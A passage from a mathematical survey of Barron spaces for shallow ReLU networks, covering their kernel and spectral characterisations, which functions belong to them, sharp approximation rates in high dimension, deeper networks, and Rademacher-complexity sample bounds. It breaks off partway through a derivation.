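Barron space also has a description in terms of kernel methods, which learn only the output weights of features fixed in advance. Fix a probability distribution π over neurons with ‖w‖_1 + |b| = 1. It defines a kernel, a measure of similarity between two inputs,

k_π(x, x′) = E_π[σ(w·x + b) σ(w·x′ + b)].

The function space belonging to this kernel, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), consists of all functions

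f(x) = E_π[a(w, b) σ(w·x + b)] with E_π[a²] finite,

and the squared norm of f is the smallest possible E_π[a²]. E and colleagues prove that Barron space is the union of these spaces over all distributions π.

The Barron norm of a Barron function f is the smallest RKHS norm that any choice of the neuron distribution π gives it. The average of |a| is at most the square root of the average of a², so every function in the RKHS of π has a Barron norm no larger than its RKHS norm. To find a π that achieves equality, take the equal-weight representation of f and let π be the distribution of its neurons. The coefficient a(w, b) is then at most ‖f‖_B in absolute value, so E_π[a²] is at most ‖f‖_B², and f lies in the RKHS of π with norm at most ‖f‖_B.

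The best π depends on f. When f is a single neuron, the best π puts all its probability on that neuron, and its RKHS contains only multiples of that neuron. When f is the tent, the best π divides its probability among three neurons. If π spreads smoothly over all thresholds, its RKHS does not contain the tent, because concentrating the weight on a few neurons would make E_π[a²] infinite.

### Two spaces with one name

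Authors also use the name "Barron space" for a class with a Fourier condition. In Wu's notation, the spectral Barron norm of order s is

‖f‖_(F_s) = min ∫ (1 + ‖ω‖_Ω)^s |f̂(ω)| dω,

where the minimum runs over all extensions of f from its domain Ω to the whole space, and ‖ω‖_Ω is the largest value of |ω·x| on Ω. Barron's condition of 1993 corresponds to s = 1. The spectral Barron space of order s does not depend on the neuron function, whereas the Barron space of averages of neurons does. To keep them apart, Caragea and colleagues write "Fourier-analytic" and "infinite-width" Barron spaces, and others write "spectral" and "representational". Here, "Barron space" without an adjective always means averages of ReLU neurons.

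Functions of one variable show how the two differ. For a smooth f on the interval from 0 to 1, integrating twice gives

f(x) = f(0) + f′(0)x + ∫_0^1 f″(t) σ(x − t) dt.

This is an infinitely wide ReLU network with one neuron for each t, whose kink is at t and whose output weight is f″(t). E and Wojtowytsch show that, up to a constant factor, the Barron norm is |f(0)| + |f′(0)| + ∫|f″|. A kink in f adds the size of its jump in slope to the integral. One-dimensional Barron space contains exactly the functions whose slope has finite total variation, meaning that the sizes of all its rises and falls have a finite sum.

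The slope of the wave sin(kx) swings between k and −k about k/π times on this interval, so its total variation is about 2k²/π. A ReLU network thus pays for a wave in proportion to the square of its frequency. A network of step neurons pays only for the rises and falls of the wave itself, which total about 2k/π. This is why ReLU networks require a stronger Fourier condition than Barron's sigmoids. E and colleagues give the bound

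‖f‖_B ≤ 2 ∫ ‖ω‖_1² |f̂(ω)| dω + 2‖∇f(0)‖_1 + 2|f(0)|.

For the Gaussian exp(−|x|²/2) with d = 100, the integral is the average of ‖ω‖_1² over standard normal vectors, about 6,400, so the Barron norm is at most about 12,800. This guarantees an error of 0.1 on the cube with 16 billion ReLU neurons, while Barron's bound for sigmoids guarantees the same error with 2.5 million.

Wu proves inequalities in both directions. For ReLU networks and any δ between 0 and 1,

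c δ ‖f‖_(F_(1−δ)) ≤ ‖f‖_B ≤ C ‖f‖_(F_2),

where c and C are fixed constants that do not depend on d. The upper bound restates the sufficient condition with two powers of the frequency, which earlier authors had established. The lower bound is new and shows that every Barron function satisfies a Fourier condition with any power below 1. Neither exponent can improve. The tent has a Barron norm of at most 3, while its spectral norm of order 1 is infinite, so δ cannot be 0. As for the upper bound, Caragea and colleagues proved that the spectral space of order s lies inside Barron space only if s is at least 2.

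It follows that Barron's class of 1993 and the ReLU Barron space overlap without either containing the other. A one-variable function that satisfies Barron's condition but lies outside the ReLU space is

f(x) = Σ sin(2π 2^k x) / (2π 2^k k²), summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

Its slope is Σ cos(2π 2^k x)/k², so C_f = Σ 1/k² ≈ 1.64. But the slope has infinite total variation on the interval from 0 to 1. If the total variation were a finite number V, a cosine term with n cycles on the interval could have amplitude at most V/(πn). The term with 2^k cycles has amplitude 1/k², so V would have to be at least π2^k/k² for every k. This lower bound exceeds 8,000 at k = 20 and grows without limit.

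ReLU networks can nevertheless approximate this function at the usual rate. E and Wojtowytsch point out that σ(z + 1) − σ(z) is a sigmoid, so Barron's theorem applies to ReLU networks with two neurons per sigmoid. With r = 1, a network of 2m ReLU neurons can achieve an L2 error of at most about 3.3/√m. As the error falls, the ramps that replace the steps must become steeper, which increases the path norm. Barron space therefore doesn't contain every function that ReLU networks approximate at the rate m^(−1/2), but by the converse theorem it contains those they can approximate with a bounded path norm.

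### Measuring folds directly

Greg Ongie and colleagues (2019), and Rahul Parhi and Robert Nowak (2021), describe nearly the same functions without mentioning a distribution of neurons. They use the Radon transform, which gives a function's integral over every hyperplane (a line if d = 2, a plane if d = 3). A ReLU neuron bends only along one hyperplane, which its direction and offset determine. After suitable differentiation, the Radon transform gives the weight a network must put on the neurons that bend along each hyperplane. Adding up the absolute weights produces a norm.

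With one input, the hyperplanes are points and the norm is ∫|f″|. With d inputs, the formula involves d + 1 derivatives of f, in a generalized sense that allows for kinks. Functions in the space still need not be very smooth, since a single neuron has a finite norm.

In *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rezaei and Wojtowytsch (2026) explain that the Radon-type and Barron spaces differ mostly in whether the norm limits the size of the threshold b. For example, a tent of height 1 with folds at 999, 1,000 and 1,001 has slope jumps of 1, −2 and 1, so its Radon-type norm is 4, the same as for a tent centered at 0. Its Barron norm on the whole real line is on the order of 4,000, because that norm also counts the size of each neuron's threshold. On a bounded domain the difference matters much less.

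### Which functions belong

Every Barron function is Lipschitz, because a neuron a σ(w·x + b) has slope at most |a||w| and the slope of the average is therefore at most ‖f‖_B. This rules out jumps and functions such as √x, whose slope is unbounded near 0. Sufficiently smooth functions are always Barron functions. E and Wojtowytsch require more than d/2 + 2 square-integrable derivatives, about as many as Barron needs for a finite C_f.

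Some functions that look unsuited to two-layer networks have moderate Barron norms. For example, the Euclidean length |x| has a Barron norm of order √d when the weights are measured by their Euclidean length. By symmetry, the average of the neurons σ(ν·x) over all unit vectors ν depends only on the length of x, and it is a multiple of |x|. A typical coordinate of a unit vector has size about 1/√d, so the multiple is of order 1/√d, and the network must scale its output by a factor of order √d to recover |x|.

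Another example is the function 1/√(1 + |x|²), which decays in every direction. It equals the average of exp(−(ν·x)²/2) over vectors ν with independent standard normal coordinates. Each term is a one-dimensional bell curve whose Barron norm is at most a constant times 1 + |ν|, so the norm of the average is also of order √d. A finite two-layer ReLU network with two or more inputs cannot vanish outside a bounded region unless it is zero everywhere, but E and Wojtowytsch construct infinitely wide ones that decay as fast as any given power of 1/|x|.

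The more distinctive restriction is on kinks. E and Wojtowytsch prove that every Barron function is a sum of at most countably many Barron functions, one of which is continuously differentiable. Each of the others depends on x only through its projection onto some k directions, where k can be anything from 1 to d, and has a kink at a single point of that k-dimensional space. In the full space, its kink is therefore a flat set of dimension d − k. This set is a hyperplane for a single neuron (k = 1), a point for |x| (k = d), and the line x_1 = x_2 = 0 for √(x_1² + x_2²) with three inputs (k = 2).

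The theorem rests on a formula for the jump in slope. Write f as an integral of neurons against a signed measure μ, and move through a point x in the direction v. The slope of f jumps by

∫ |w·v| dμ(w, b), taken over the neurons with w·x + b = 0.

Only neurons with a kink at x contribute. Because the total weight is finite, at most countably many individual neurons can have positive weight. Once those are removed, at most countably many one-parameter families can have positive weight, and so on in higher dimensions.

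### Why max(|x|², 1) is not a Barron function

The function f(x) = max(|x|², 1) equals 1 inside the unit ball and |x|² outside it. On the ball of radius 2 its slope is at most 4, so it is Lipschitz there. It can be written as f(x) = 1 + σ(|x|² − 1), where σ is the ReLU and |x|² is itself a Barron function on the ball. But its radial slope jumps from 0 to 2 at every point of the unit sphere.

With one input, the sphere is the two points −1 and 1. On the interval from −2 to 2, the two curved parts of f together contribute 4 to the integral of |f″|, and each kink contributes 2. The total is 8, so f belongs to Barron space.

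With two inputs, it does not, and the jump formula gives a short proof. Suppose a measure μ of finite total weight represents f. The slope of f jumps at each point x of the unit circle, so the neurons that fold at x must have nonzero weight. Each of these neurons folds along a line through x.

At most countably many individual neurons can have positive weight. Each folds along a straight line, which meets the circle in at most two points, so together these neurons fold at only countably many points of the circle. After removing them from μ, consider two different points of the circle. Only one line passes through both, so only two neurons, up to rescaling, fold at both points, one for each orientation of the line, and neither has any weight left. The families of neurons that fold at different points therefore share no weight, and at most countably many such families can have positive weight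 if the total is finite. So f would have a kink at only countably many of the circle's uncountably many points, which is a contradiction.

The case of more than two inputs follows by restricting f to a plane through the origin. A ReLU neuron restricted to a plane is a ReLU neuron in two variables, so the restriction of a Barron function is also a Barron function. The restriction of f is max(|x|², 1) in two variables, which the argument above shows is not a Barron function, so f is not one either.

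A function whose kinks are all flat may still not be a Barron function. For example, σ(x_1)σ(x_2) has a kink only along two half-lines that meet at the origin, and E and Wojtowytsch show that it isn't a Barron function on any square around the origin. So for d ≥ 2 the product of two Barron functions may not be a Barron function. For the same reason, the maximum of three or more coordinates isn't a Barron function, since it has a kink on the plane x_1 = x_2 only where x_3 is smaller than both. The only smooth invertible changes of variables that preserve Barron space are affine, meaning a linear map plus a shift.

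Two-layer networks can still approximate all of these functions, since rounding off the kinks produces functions that belong to the space. Rezaei and Wojtowytsch prove that Barron functions can approximate any Lipschitz function on a bounded domain with arbitrarily small average error in both values and slopes. The restriction on kinks matters when the kink itself is important. Their example is a thin, ring-shaped elastic sheet with inner radius 14 and outer radius 15, held at height zero along both edges. Stretching, bending and the length of each fold all add to the sheet's energy. A single circular fold halfway across the ring keeps the energy low.

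For this problem they sharpen the structure theorem. If a Barron function of two variables has kinks only on a set of finite length, and its second derivatives are square-integrable elsewhere, then the kinks lie on entire straight lines. Straight folds approximate the circular one poorly, and smoothing the fold increases the bending energy, so every Barron function, regardless of its norm, has an energy at least 1.3% above that of the circular fold. A composition of two Barron functions, which corresponds to a deeper network, represents the circular fold exactly.

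### Other neuron functions and differential equations

The definition of the Barron norm relies on the ReLU's scaling property. With the logistic sigmoid, a neuron with w = 0 and b = 0 outputs the constant a/2, but its weight |a|(‖w‖_1 + |b|) is zero, so every constant would have norm zero. E and colleagues therefore use |a|(‖w‖_1 + |b| + 1) for general neuron functions. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *On Generalized Barron Spaces for Shallow Neural Networks*, allow any weight φ(‖w‖_1 + |b|), where φ is positive, nondecreasing and grows at least as fast as the neuron function σ, up to a constant factor. They prove that each such choice gives a complete normed space and that the norm limits the function's largest value.

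This framework includes both meanings of "Barron space". Taking σ to be the ReLU and φ(t) = 1 + t gives the ordinary Barron space, while σ(z) = e^(iz) and φ(t) = (1 + t)^s give the spectral one. The same σ can produce spaces of different smoothness, because a faster-growing φ penalizes steep neurons more. If σ has k derivatives and φ grows fast enough, every function in the space has k bounded derivatives.

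Bounded derivatives are important for differential equations, where the target function is unknown and there is no formula from which to compute its norm. Chen, Lu and Lu (2021), in *On the Representation of Solutions to Elliptic PDEs in Barron Spaces*, study the equation

−∇·(A(x)∇u(x)) + c(x)u(x) = f(x) for x in d-dimensional space.

The equation can describe, for example, the steady concentration u of a substance that diffuses at rates A, decays at rate c and is supplied by a source f. Both c and the diffusion rate in every direction must stay above fixed positive constants. Chen and colleagues ask whether the solution has a small Barron norm whenever A, c and f do. They use smooth, bounded activation functions, limit every inner weight vector w to a fixed maximum length, and count only the output weights in the norm.

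Their theorem shows that for every ε there is a Barron function within ε of the solution, counting errors in both values and slopes, whose Barron norm is at most of order (d/ε)^(C log(1/ε)). It does not show that the solution itself is in the space. With cosine neurons the bound improves to d^(C log(1/ε)). The proof tracks the Barron norm through the steps of an iterative method for solving the equation. A preconditioner, which rescales the correction at each step, makes the error shrink by a fixed factor each time, so the number of steps grows like log(1/ε). Each step can multiply the norm by a power of d, so the logarithm appears in the exponent.

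For a fixed accuracy ε, the bound is polynomial in d, but the power rises as ε falls. For illustration, with C = 1 and natural logarithms, the cosine bound at d = 100 is about 40,000 for ε = 0.1 and 1.6 billion for ε = 0.01. Grids with spacing ε would have 10^100 and 10^200 points, respectively.

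## How much faster than one over the square root of the width

Random sampling of m neurons gives an L2 error of order m^(−1/2), and no method of choosing m functions improves on this order for every collection of functions. For example, suppose f is the average of 2m orthogonal functions of L2 norm 1. The best combination of m of them matches m terms of the average and misses the other m, each of which has weight 1/(2m), so the error is √m/(2m) = 1/(2√m). Neurons, however, come in continuous families. Slightly turning or shifting a neuron's fold hardly changes its output, and this similarity between neurons makes a faster rate possible.

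### Grouping similar neurons

A ReLU neuron whose weight vector w has length 1 has d free parameters, d − 1 for the direction of w and one for the threshold b. Suppose f is a weighted average of such neurons and their negatives. We divide the set of possible parameters into m cells, each about m^(−1/d) across, pick one representative neuron in each cell, and write every neuron in the average as its representative plus a difference. The weighted average of the representatives is already a network with m neurons, so we only need to sample the differences. If every difference has L2 size at most ε, m random draws approximate their average with error at most ε/√m. The whole network has at most 2m neurons.

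The size of ε depends on how quickly a neuron's output changes with its parameters. Two step neurons whose parameters differ by δ disagree only on a strip or wedge of width about δ, so their L2 distance is about √δ. With δ = m^(−1/d), the error becomes m^(−1/2 − 1/(2d)). Makovoz obtained this rate in 1996 for certain sigmoidal neurons. Two ReLU neurons differ by at most about δ at every input, so their error becomes m^(−1/2 − 1/d). Klusowski and Barron proved this rate in 2018 for the ReLU and its square.

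Siegel and Xu (2021), in *Sharp Bounds on the Approximation Rates, Metric Entropy, and n-widths*, replace the single representative with an interpolation between several. At a fixed input x, the output of a ReLU neuron is linear in w and b until the fold passes over x. A combination of d + 1 fixed neurons from a cell therefore reproduces every other neuron in that cell almost exactly, except at inputs where some neuron of the cell folds. Those inputs fill a strip of width about δ, and the mismatch there is of order δ, so its L2 size is δ · √δ = δ^(3/2). Sampling these much smaller differences gives an error of order

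m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)).

The same method covers the neurons max(z, 0)^k, known as ReLU^k, where k = 0 stands for the step. The rate is then

m^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)).

For k = 0 this is Makovoz's rate. For k = 1, Francis Bach had already obtained the same exponent by a different method, and for k ≥ 2 the result was new. The construction uses a larger network, with d + 1 interpolating neurons per cell for the ReLU and 5,151 per cell for k = 2 and d = 100. Siegel and Xu warn that the constants in their rates may be quite large.

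### Why the exponent cannot improve

The matching lower bound uses Kolmogorov's metric entropy, which measures the size of a set of functions. Here the set is the unit ball of the ReLU^k space, which consists of all averages of these neurons with total weight at most 1. Let ε_N be the smallest radius for which 2^N balls cover the set. N bits can name any one of the 2^N centers, so they can specify any function in the set to accuracy ε_N.

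Siegel and Xu encode a network with bounded weights by rounding each of its m neurons to an entry in a finite list whose length is a power of m, which takes on the order of log m bits per neuron, and rounding the output weights similarly. If such networks of width m came within m^(−α) of every function in the unit ball, about m log m bits would be enough to specify any such function to an accuracy of order m^(−α).

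Siegel and Xu show that this is impossible when α is too large by constructing many functions in the unit ball that lie far apart. For the ReLU, each function is a ripple that varies in only one direction and vanishes outside a strip of width δ. With a total weight of order 1, a ripple can have height of order δ, so its L2 size is about δ^(3/2). About 1/δ parallel strips fit side by side in each direction, and there are about δ^(−(d−1)) sufficiently different directions, so there are about N = δ^(−d) ripples in total. Strips in different directions cross, and the inner products of their ripples could add up. Siegel and Xu prevent this by choosing a profile whose first 2d − 1 moments vanish, so that the positive and negative parts nearly cancel wherever two strips cross.

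The unit ball also contains the average of the N ripples with every possible choice of plus and minus signs. Two such averages that differ in half of their signs are about √2 · δ^(3/2)/√N apart. No list of 2^N centers can therefore achieve an accuracy better than a constant times

N^(−1/2) δ^(3/2) = N^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)).

This matches the upper bound, with N in place of m, and the factor log m does not affect the exponent. Earlier lower bounds by Makovoz and by Klusowski and Barron used waves instead of ripples. A wave of frequency 1/δ with total ReLU weight of order 1 has an amplitude of about δ², smaller than the δ^(3/2) of ripples, so these bounds did not rule out an exponent as high as 1/2 + 2/d.

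The counting argument needs some limit on the output weights. *Sharp Lower Bounds on the Approximation Rate of Shallow Neural Networks* (2021) notes that limiting the largest weight is enough, even if the sum of the weights grows. Without any limit, a different argument still rules out errors below a constant times (m log m)^(−1/2 − (2k+1)/(2d)), and whether the logarithm can be removed is an open problem. Siegel and Xu prove that no approximation method with m parameters, neural network or not, achieves a better exponent on this class if the parameters must depend continuously on the target.

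### The gain in high dimension

For the ReLU, the sharp exponent is 1/2 + 3/(2d) = (d + 3)/(2d).

| Inputs d | Exponent | Factor in neurons for a tenth of the error | Extra factor m^(−3/(2d)) at m = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 3.2 | 0.000000001 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 35 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 0.515 | 87 | 0.81 |
| 1,000 | 0.5015 | 99 | 0.98 |

With one input, the exponent is 2, the same as for piecewise linear interpolation. Ten equal pieces approximate x² on [0, 1] to within 0.0025, and a hundred pieces to within 0.000025. With a hundred inputs, reducing the error tenfold takes 87 times as many neurons, compared with 100 times under Barron's rate.

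The last column makes the improved rate look better than it is, since it leaves out constants that depend on d. These constants matter because halving the width of every parameter cell in all d parameters takes 2^d times as many cells, a factor of about 10^30 for d = 100. A network with a million neurons has far too few cells for any of them to contain only similar neurons, so in practice grouping gains nothing over plain sampling.

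A larger k raises the exponent, but at d = 100 it takes k = 50 to reach an exponent of 1. The functions in that space have about 50 derivatives, so the faster rate relies on smoothness that grows with d, as classical methods do. For functions of fixed smoothness, the exponent is essentially 1/2 in high dimension.

### When the shape of the domain matters

*Boundary Geometry Determines Optimal Shallow ReLU Approximation under Weighted Coefficient Constraints* (Yang and Shi, 2026) shows that the exponent (d + 3)/(2d) is optimal for two-layer ReLU networks on every convex body (a closed, bounded convex set with nonempty interior). This holds when the error is measured by the average of its q-th power, for any finite q of at least 2. The shape of the domain affects only the constant.

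This changes if the norm penalizes neurons less when they are active on only a small part of the domain. On the unit ball, the neuron σ(w·x − 0.99) never exceeds 0.01 and is zero on most of the ball, so its contribution to the function can stay small even when its output weight is large. Yang and Shi penalize each neuron by h · θ^η per unit of output weight, where h is its largest output and θ is the fraction of the domain on which it is active. This penalty is the neuron's largest output when η = 0 and roughly its L2 norm when η = 1/2. Raising η lowers the penalty on neurons with small θ, which admits more functions.

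For d = 3 and η = 2/5, the optimal L2 exponent is 1 on a cube, which is the classical value, but 4/5 on a circular cylinder and 7/10 on a ball. The exponents differ because of how many small caps (regions sliced off by a single flat cut) fit along the boundary without overlapping. This number grows as a power of 1/θ on a ball, but more slowly than any power on a cube. Neurons on separate caps are orthogonal, so a ball has ever larger sets of orthogonal neurons, as in the example of 2m orthogonal functions. With η = 1/2, the weight on each of those neurons is about its L2 size, and the exponent on the ball falls to exactly 1/2. By Yang and Shi's formula, a three-dimensional ball keeps the classical exponent up to η = 1/4, while the best earlier weighting corresponds to η = 1/8.

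### Worst-case error and derivatives

The sampling argument controls an average error. In the uniform distance, an arbitrary collection of functions may have no guaranteed rate, but neurons again do better. According to *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks* (2025), Barron established the rate m^(−1/2) in the uniform distance, with step neurons, for functions that satisfy his Fourier condition. Siegel (2023), in *Optimal Approximation of Zonoids and Uniform Approximation by Shallow Neural Networks*, proves that ReLU^k networks reach the full exponent 1/2 + (2k+1)/(2d) in the uniform distance, so the worst-case error shrinks at the same rate as the average error, although the constant depends on d and k.

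His proof grew out of a problem in geometry, which asks how closely a zonotope with m vectors can approximate a given zonoid. A zonotope is the solid of all sums x_1v_1 + … + x_mv_m, where the v_i are fixed vectors and each coefficient x_i lies between −1 and 1. For example, a regular hexagon is a zonotope with three vectors. Zonoids, such as a round ball, are the limits of zonotopes.

A zonotope extends a distance of |x·v_1| + … + |x·v_m| from its center in the direction x. This sum is the output of a two-layer network whose neurons compute absolute values, so approximating the solid in every direction at once is the same as approximating a function in the uniform distance. The optimal error in d + 1 dimensions is of order m^(−1/2 − 3/(2d)). For the disk (d = 1) this is m^(−2), which regular polygons with 2m sides achieve, and for the ordinary three-dimensional ball it is m^(−5/4). Matoušek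 had proved the upper bound for d ≥ 4, and for d = 2 and 3 with an extra factor of √(log m), which Siegel removed.

The proof uses discrepancy theory, the study of how evenly one can split a set in two. It starts from a very wide network with equal weights and divides the neurons into two halves whose sums nearly agree at every input. One half, with its weights doubled, then replaces the whole network, and the process repeats until m neurons remain. To avoid checking infinitely many inputs, Siegel constructs a set of at most (C/δ)^d test inputs, where C is a constant. Every other input is near a test input, with less than a fraction δ of the neurons folding between the two.

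Differential equations also require accurate slopes. The derivative of an average of neurons is the average of their derivatives, a fact that Lu and Zhang prove for their general spaces when the neuron function is smooth enough. A sample of neurons that approximates f can therefore approximate its derivatives at the same time. Siegel's theorem bounds the largest error in all derivatives up to order r by a constant times

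m^(−1/2 − (2(k−r)+1)/(2d)), for r from 0 to k.

Each derivative lowers the exponent by 1/d. For a ReLU network with ten inputs, the exponent is 0.65 for the values and 0.55 for the slopes. With a hundred inputs, the exponents are 0.515 and 0.505, so in high dimension the error in the slopes shrinks almost as fast as the error in the values.

### Smoother functions

Stronger Fourier conditions also improve the exponent, by an amount that shrinks as d grows. Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, report a 2022 result of Siegel and Xu that networks of cosine neurons reach the optimal L2 rate m^(−1/2 − s/d) for functions with a finite spectral Barron norm of order s.

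The idea resembles the grouping of neurons. On a cube, one can write f as a sum of waves whose frequencies lie on a regular grid. About m grid points lie within a distance of order m^(1/d) from the origin, and the network includes all of their waves exactly. The remaining waves have higher frequencies, so the spectral condition limits their total strength to the order of m^(−s/d). Sampling m of them leaves an error of order m^(−1/2−s/d).

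For two-layer ReLU networks and s ≥ 1/2, Siegel and Xu proved an exponent of 1/2 + (2s − 1)/(2d + 2), with a maximum of 2, apart from logarithmic factors. With d = 100 and s = 2, this is about 0.515, compared with 0.52 for cosine networks. An exponent of 1 requires s = d/2 (50 here) for cosine networks and s = d for classical expansions in polynomials or splines, so in both cases the required smoothness grows in proportion to d.

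### Deeper networks

Adding layers helps most with rough functions, those whose Fourier transforms decay too slowly for Barron's condition. Liao and Ming (2023), in *Spectral Barron space for deep neural network approximation*, consider networks with L hidden layers of about m neurons each. All hidden layers use ReLU neurons except the last, which uses a sigmoidal function. If v is the integral of ‖ω‖_1^s |f̂(ω)| and sL is at most 1/2, some such network on the unit cube has an L2 error of at most

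29v/m^(sL).

The constant 29 does not depend on d. With one hidden layer and s = 1/2, the rate is m^(−1/2), so half a power of the frequency is enough for this rate, whereas Barron's condition requires a full power. With two hidden layers, a quarter of a power is enough.

The gain comes from composing waves. When a triangle wave with n_1 peaks feeds into a function with n_2 periods that is symmetric about the middle of each period, the result has 2n_1n_2 periods, but the layers need only about n_1 and n_2 neurons. Building a wave of frequency ω with L layers therefore takes on the order of ‖ω‖_1^(1/L) neurons per layer, instead of ‖ω‖_1 in a single layer. With three layers and ‖ω‖_1 equal to one million, that is about a hundred neurons per layer, before a constant factor of up to 12.

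Liao and Ming then sample waves, drawing high frequencies less often because they need more neurons. They draw ω with probability ‖ω‖_1^(−s) |f̂(ω)|/Q, where Q makes the probabilities add up to 1. Ignoring fixed factors and a separate treatment of frequencies below 1, M draws give an average squared error of at most Qv/M, and the average of m^(2sL) is at most Mv/Q. The product of these bounds is v², so the squared error is of order v²/m^(2sL). The bound on the width m uses the inequality (c_1 + … + c_M)^p ≤ c_1^p + … + c_M^p with p = 2sL, which holds only for p up to 1, so the theorem gives no rate faster than m^(−1/2). If the last hidden layer consists of step neurons, the rate m^(−sL) is the best possible, since for every m some function with v close to 1 has an error of nearly 1/(8m^(sL)) or more.

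Deep networks of fixed width can approximate functions whose Fourier transforms decay even more slowly. In *Sobolev Approximation of Deep ReLU Networks in Log-Barron Space*, Song, Ko and Hong (2026) require only that the integral of log_2(2 + ‖ω‖_1) |f̂(ω)| be finite. Every spectral condition of positive order s implies this one. They prove that a ReLU network with d + 4 neurons per layer and m layers has an L2 error of order m^(−1/2). Composing layers multiplies frequencies, so the depth needed for a wave grows only with the logarithm of its frequency. With an additional factor of 1 + ‖ω‖_1 in the integral, the same rate holds for the error in the first derivatives. At d = 100, each layer has about 10,900 parameters, compared with 102 for each neuron in a two-layer network.

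Song and colleagues also trained deep networks on synthetic functions with 11 to 27 inputs. The error fell by several orders of magnitude as the depth grew, at a similar pace for every d. But the targets were finite sums of waves, which satisfy spectral conditions of every order. The experiment therefore supports the claim about dimension but does not test whether the logarithmic condition is enough.

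Ma and Yang show that, for every s > 0, deep ReLU networks with S nonzero parameters and depth of order (log S)² achieve a uniform error of order S^(−1/2 − s/d), apart from logarithmic factors. This rate matches that of cosine networks and is faster than the known rates for two-layer ReLU networks with equally many parameters. Ma and Yang also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for networks of this depth with bounded weights. At d = 100 and s = 1, the exponent is −0.51.

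Much deeper networks might do better than this limit. When the width stays fixed and only the depth grows, Ma and Yang's lower bound allows an exponent of up to 1 + 2s/d, which is twice as large. Very deep networks reach doubled rates for classical smooth functions, but it is an open question whether they can for spectral Barron functions.

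## How the Barron norm limits the number of samples needed

A network that fits n samples of a function f may still be wrong at other inputs. Early bounds on this estimation error depended on the number of parameters, because a network with enough parameters can fit any n values, even noise. A good fit is then no evidence that the network is accurate at new inputs.

Barron's sample bound of 1994 is of this kind. For a suitably regularized network of width m, the mean squared error on new inputs is at most of order

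C_f²/m + (md/n) ln n.

Here C_f²/m is the squared approximation error from his 1993 theorem, and (md/n) ln n is the estimation error, which grows with the parameter count md. The sum is smallest when m is about C_f √(n/(d ln n)), where it equals 2C_f √(d ln n/n). The number of samples needed for a given accuracy therefore grows roughly in proportion to d rather than exponentially. But for small color images with d = 3,072 and n = 50,000 samples, even C_f = 1 gives a best width of about one neuron and a bound of 1.6. At a width of 10,000, the network has 30.7 million parameters and the estimation term exceeds 6,000. Practitioners routinely train networks of this size, and the networks predict well.

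The parameter count can be misleading. Replacing a neuron aσ(w·x + b) with two copies, each with output weight a/2, adds d + 2 parameters but changes neither the function the network computes nor its path norm. Repeating this gives arbitrarily wide networks that fit the data no better than the original. In *The Sample Complexity of Pattern Classification with Neural Networks* (1998), Peter Bartlett proved a bound that does not depend on the width. It applies to two-layer sigmoidal networks in which the absolute values of the weights feeding into each neuron add up to at most A. The probability of misclassifying a new input is then at most an error measured on the training data plus a term of order A³ √(ln d/n), up to logarithmic factors in A and n.

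### Fitting random signs

Most later bounds of this type use the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class F of functions can match random signs. Toss a fair coin for each of n inputs x_1, …, x_n to get signs ξ_1, …, ξ_n, each +1 or −1. The complexity is

Rad_n(F) = (1/n) E[max over f in F of ξ_1 f(x_1) + … + ξ_n f(x_n)],

where E averages over the coin tosses. A class with a single function has complexity 0, because its terms cancel on average. A class of functions with values between −1 and 1 that can produce every pattern of signs on the n inputs has complexity 1.

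If the functions in F take values between −B and B, then with probability at least 1 − δ every f in F satisfies

|sample average of f − true average of f| ≤ 2E[Rad_n(F)] + B√(2 ln(2/δ)/n),

where E now averages over the choice of inputs as well. The coins enter the proof through a second, imaginary sample x′_1, …, x′_n. The true average of f is its expected average over this second sample, so the gap between the two averages comes down to the differences f(x_i) − f(x′_i). Swapping x_i and x′_i flips the sign of one difference but leaves all probabilities unchanged, since both inputs come from the same distribution. Coin tosses can therefore decide the signs without affecting the expected maximum. Separating the two halves of each difference gives the factor 2.

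For one fixed function, the law of large numbers gives a gap of order 1/√n between the average over n samples and the expected value. The largest gap over a whole class of functions can be much greater. *On the Banach spaces associated with multi-layer ReLU networks* (2020) contrasts Barron-type spaces with the class of all functions of slope at most 1, for which the largest gap shrinks only like n^(−1/d) when the dimension d is at least 3. At d = 100 and n = 50,000, this factor is still 0.9. For the functions with norm at most 1 in a Barron-type space, the largest gap shrinks like 1/√n.

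### The bound for networks of path norm Q

The derivation assumes that every coordinate of x lies between −1 and 1. Adding a constant coordinate equal to 1 to x makes the threshold b part of the weight vector w. The class consists of all networks, of any width, with path norm at most Q.

Write each weight vector as w_k = ‖w_k‖_1 u_k, so that the absolute coordinates of u_k add up to 1. The scaling property of the ReLU turns the sum in the Rademacher complexity into

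ξ_1 f(x_1) + … + ξ_n f(x_n) = a_1‖w_1‖_1 S(u_1) + … + a_m‖w_m‖_1 S(u_m),

where S(u) = ξ_1 σ(u·x_1) + … + ξ_n σ(u·x_n) measures how well a single neuron matches the signs. The absolute weights on the right add up to the path norm, so the whole sum is at most Q times the largest |S(u)|. This step removes the width. A network with a million neurons matches random signs no better than a network that puts its entire weight on the best neuron.

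Taking the absolute value of S(u) at most doubles the average of its maximum. The maximum of |S(u)| is at most the maximum of S(u) plus the maximum of −S(u), since neither maximum is negative (u = 0 gives zero). Reversing every coin flip swaps the two maxima, so they have the same average.

The next step removes the ReLU. Fix every coin except ξ_1, and let R(u) be the rest of the sum. The average over ξ_1 is half the maximum, over pairs u and u′, of

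σ(u·x_1) − σ(u′·x_1) + R(u) + R(u′).

Because the ReLU has slope at most 1, the difference between the two neurons is at most |u·x_1 − u′·x_1|. Swapping u and u′ leaves R(u) + R(u′) unchanged, so removing the absolute value signs does not change the maximum. The resulting upper bound is the original average with u·x_1 in place of σ(u·x_1). Repeating this for the other coins replaces every neuron with a linear function.

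What remains is the maximum of u·v, where v = ξ_1 x_1 + … + ξ_n x_n. The absolute coordinates of u add up to at most 1, so the best u puts all its weight on the largest coordinate of v. Each coordinate is a random walk of n steps, none longer than 1, and the largest of d such walks is not much larger than a typical one. For every λ > 0,

e^(λE[max]) ≤ E[e^(λ·max)] ≤ 2d · e^(λ²n/2),

because the maximum is one of the 2d numbers ±v_j and each of these has E[e^(±λv_j)] ≤ e^(λ²n/2). Taking logarithms gives E[max] ≤ ln(2d)/λ + λn/2. With λ = √(2 ln(2d)/n) the right-hand side is √(2n ln(2d)). Dividing by n and restoring the factors 2 and Q yields

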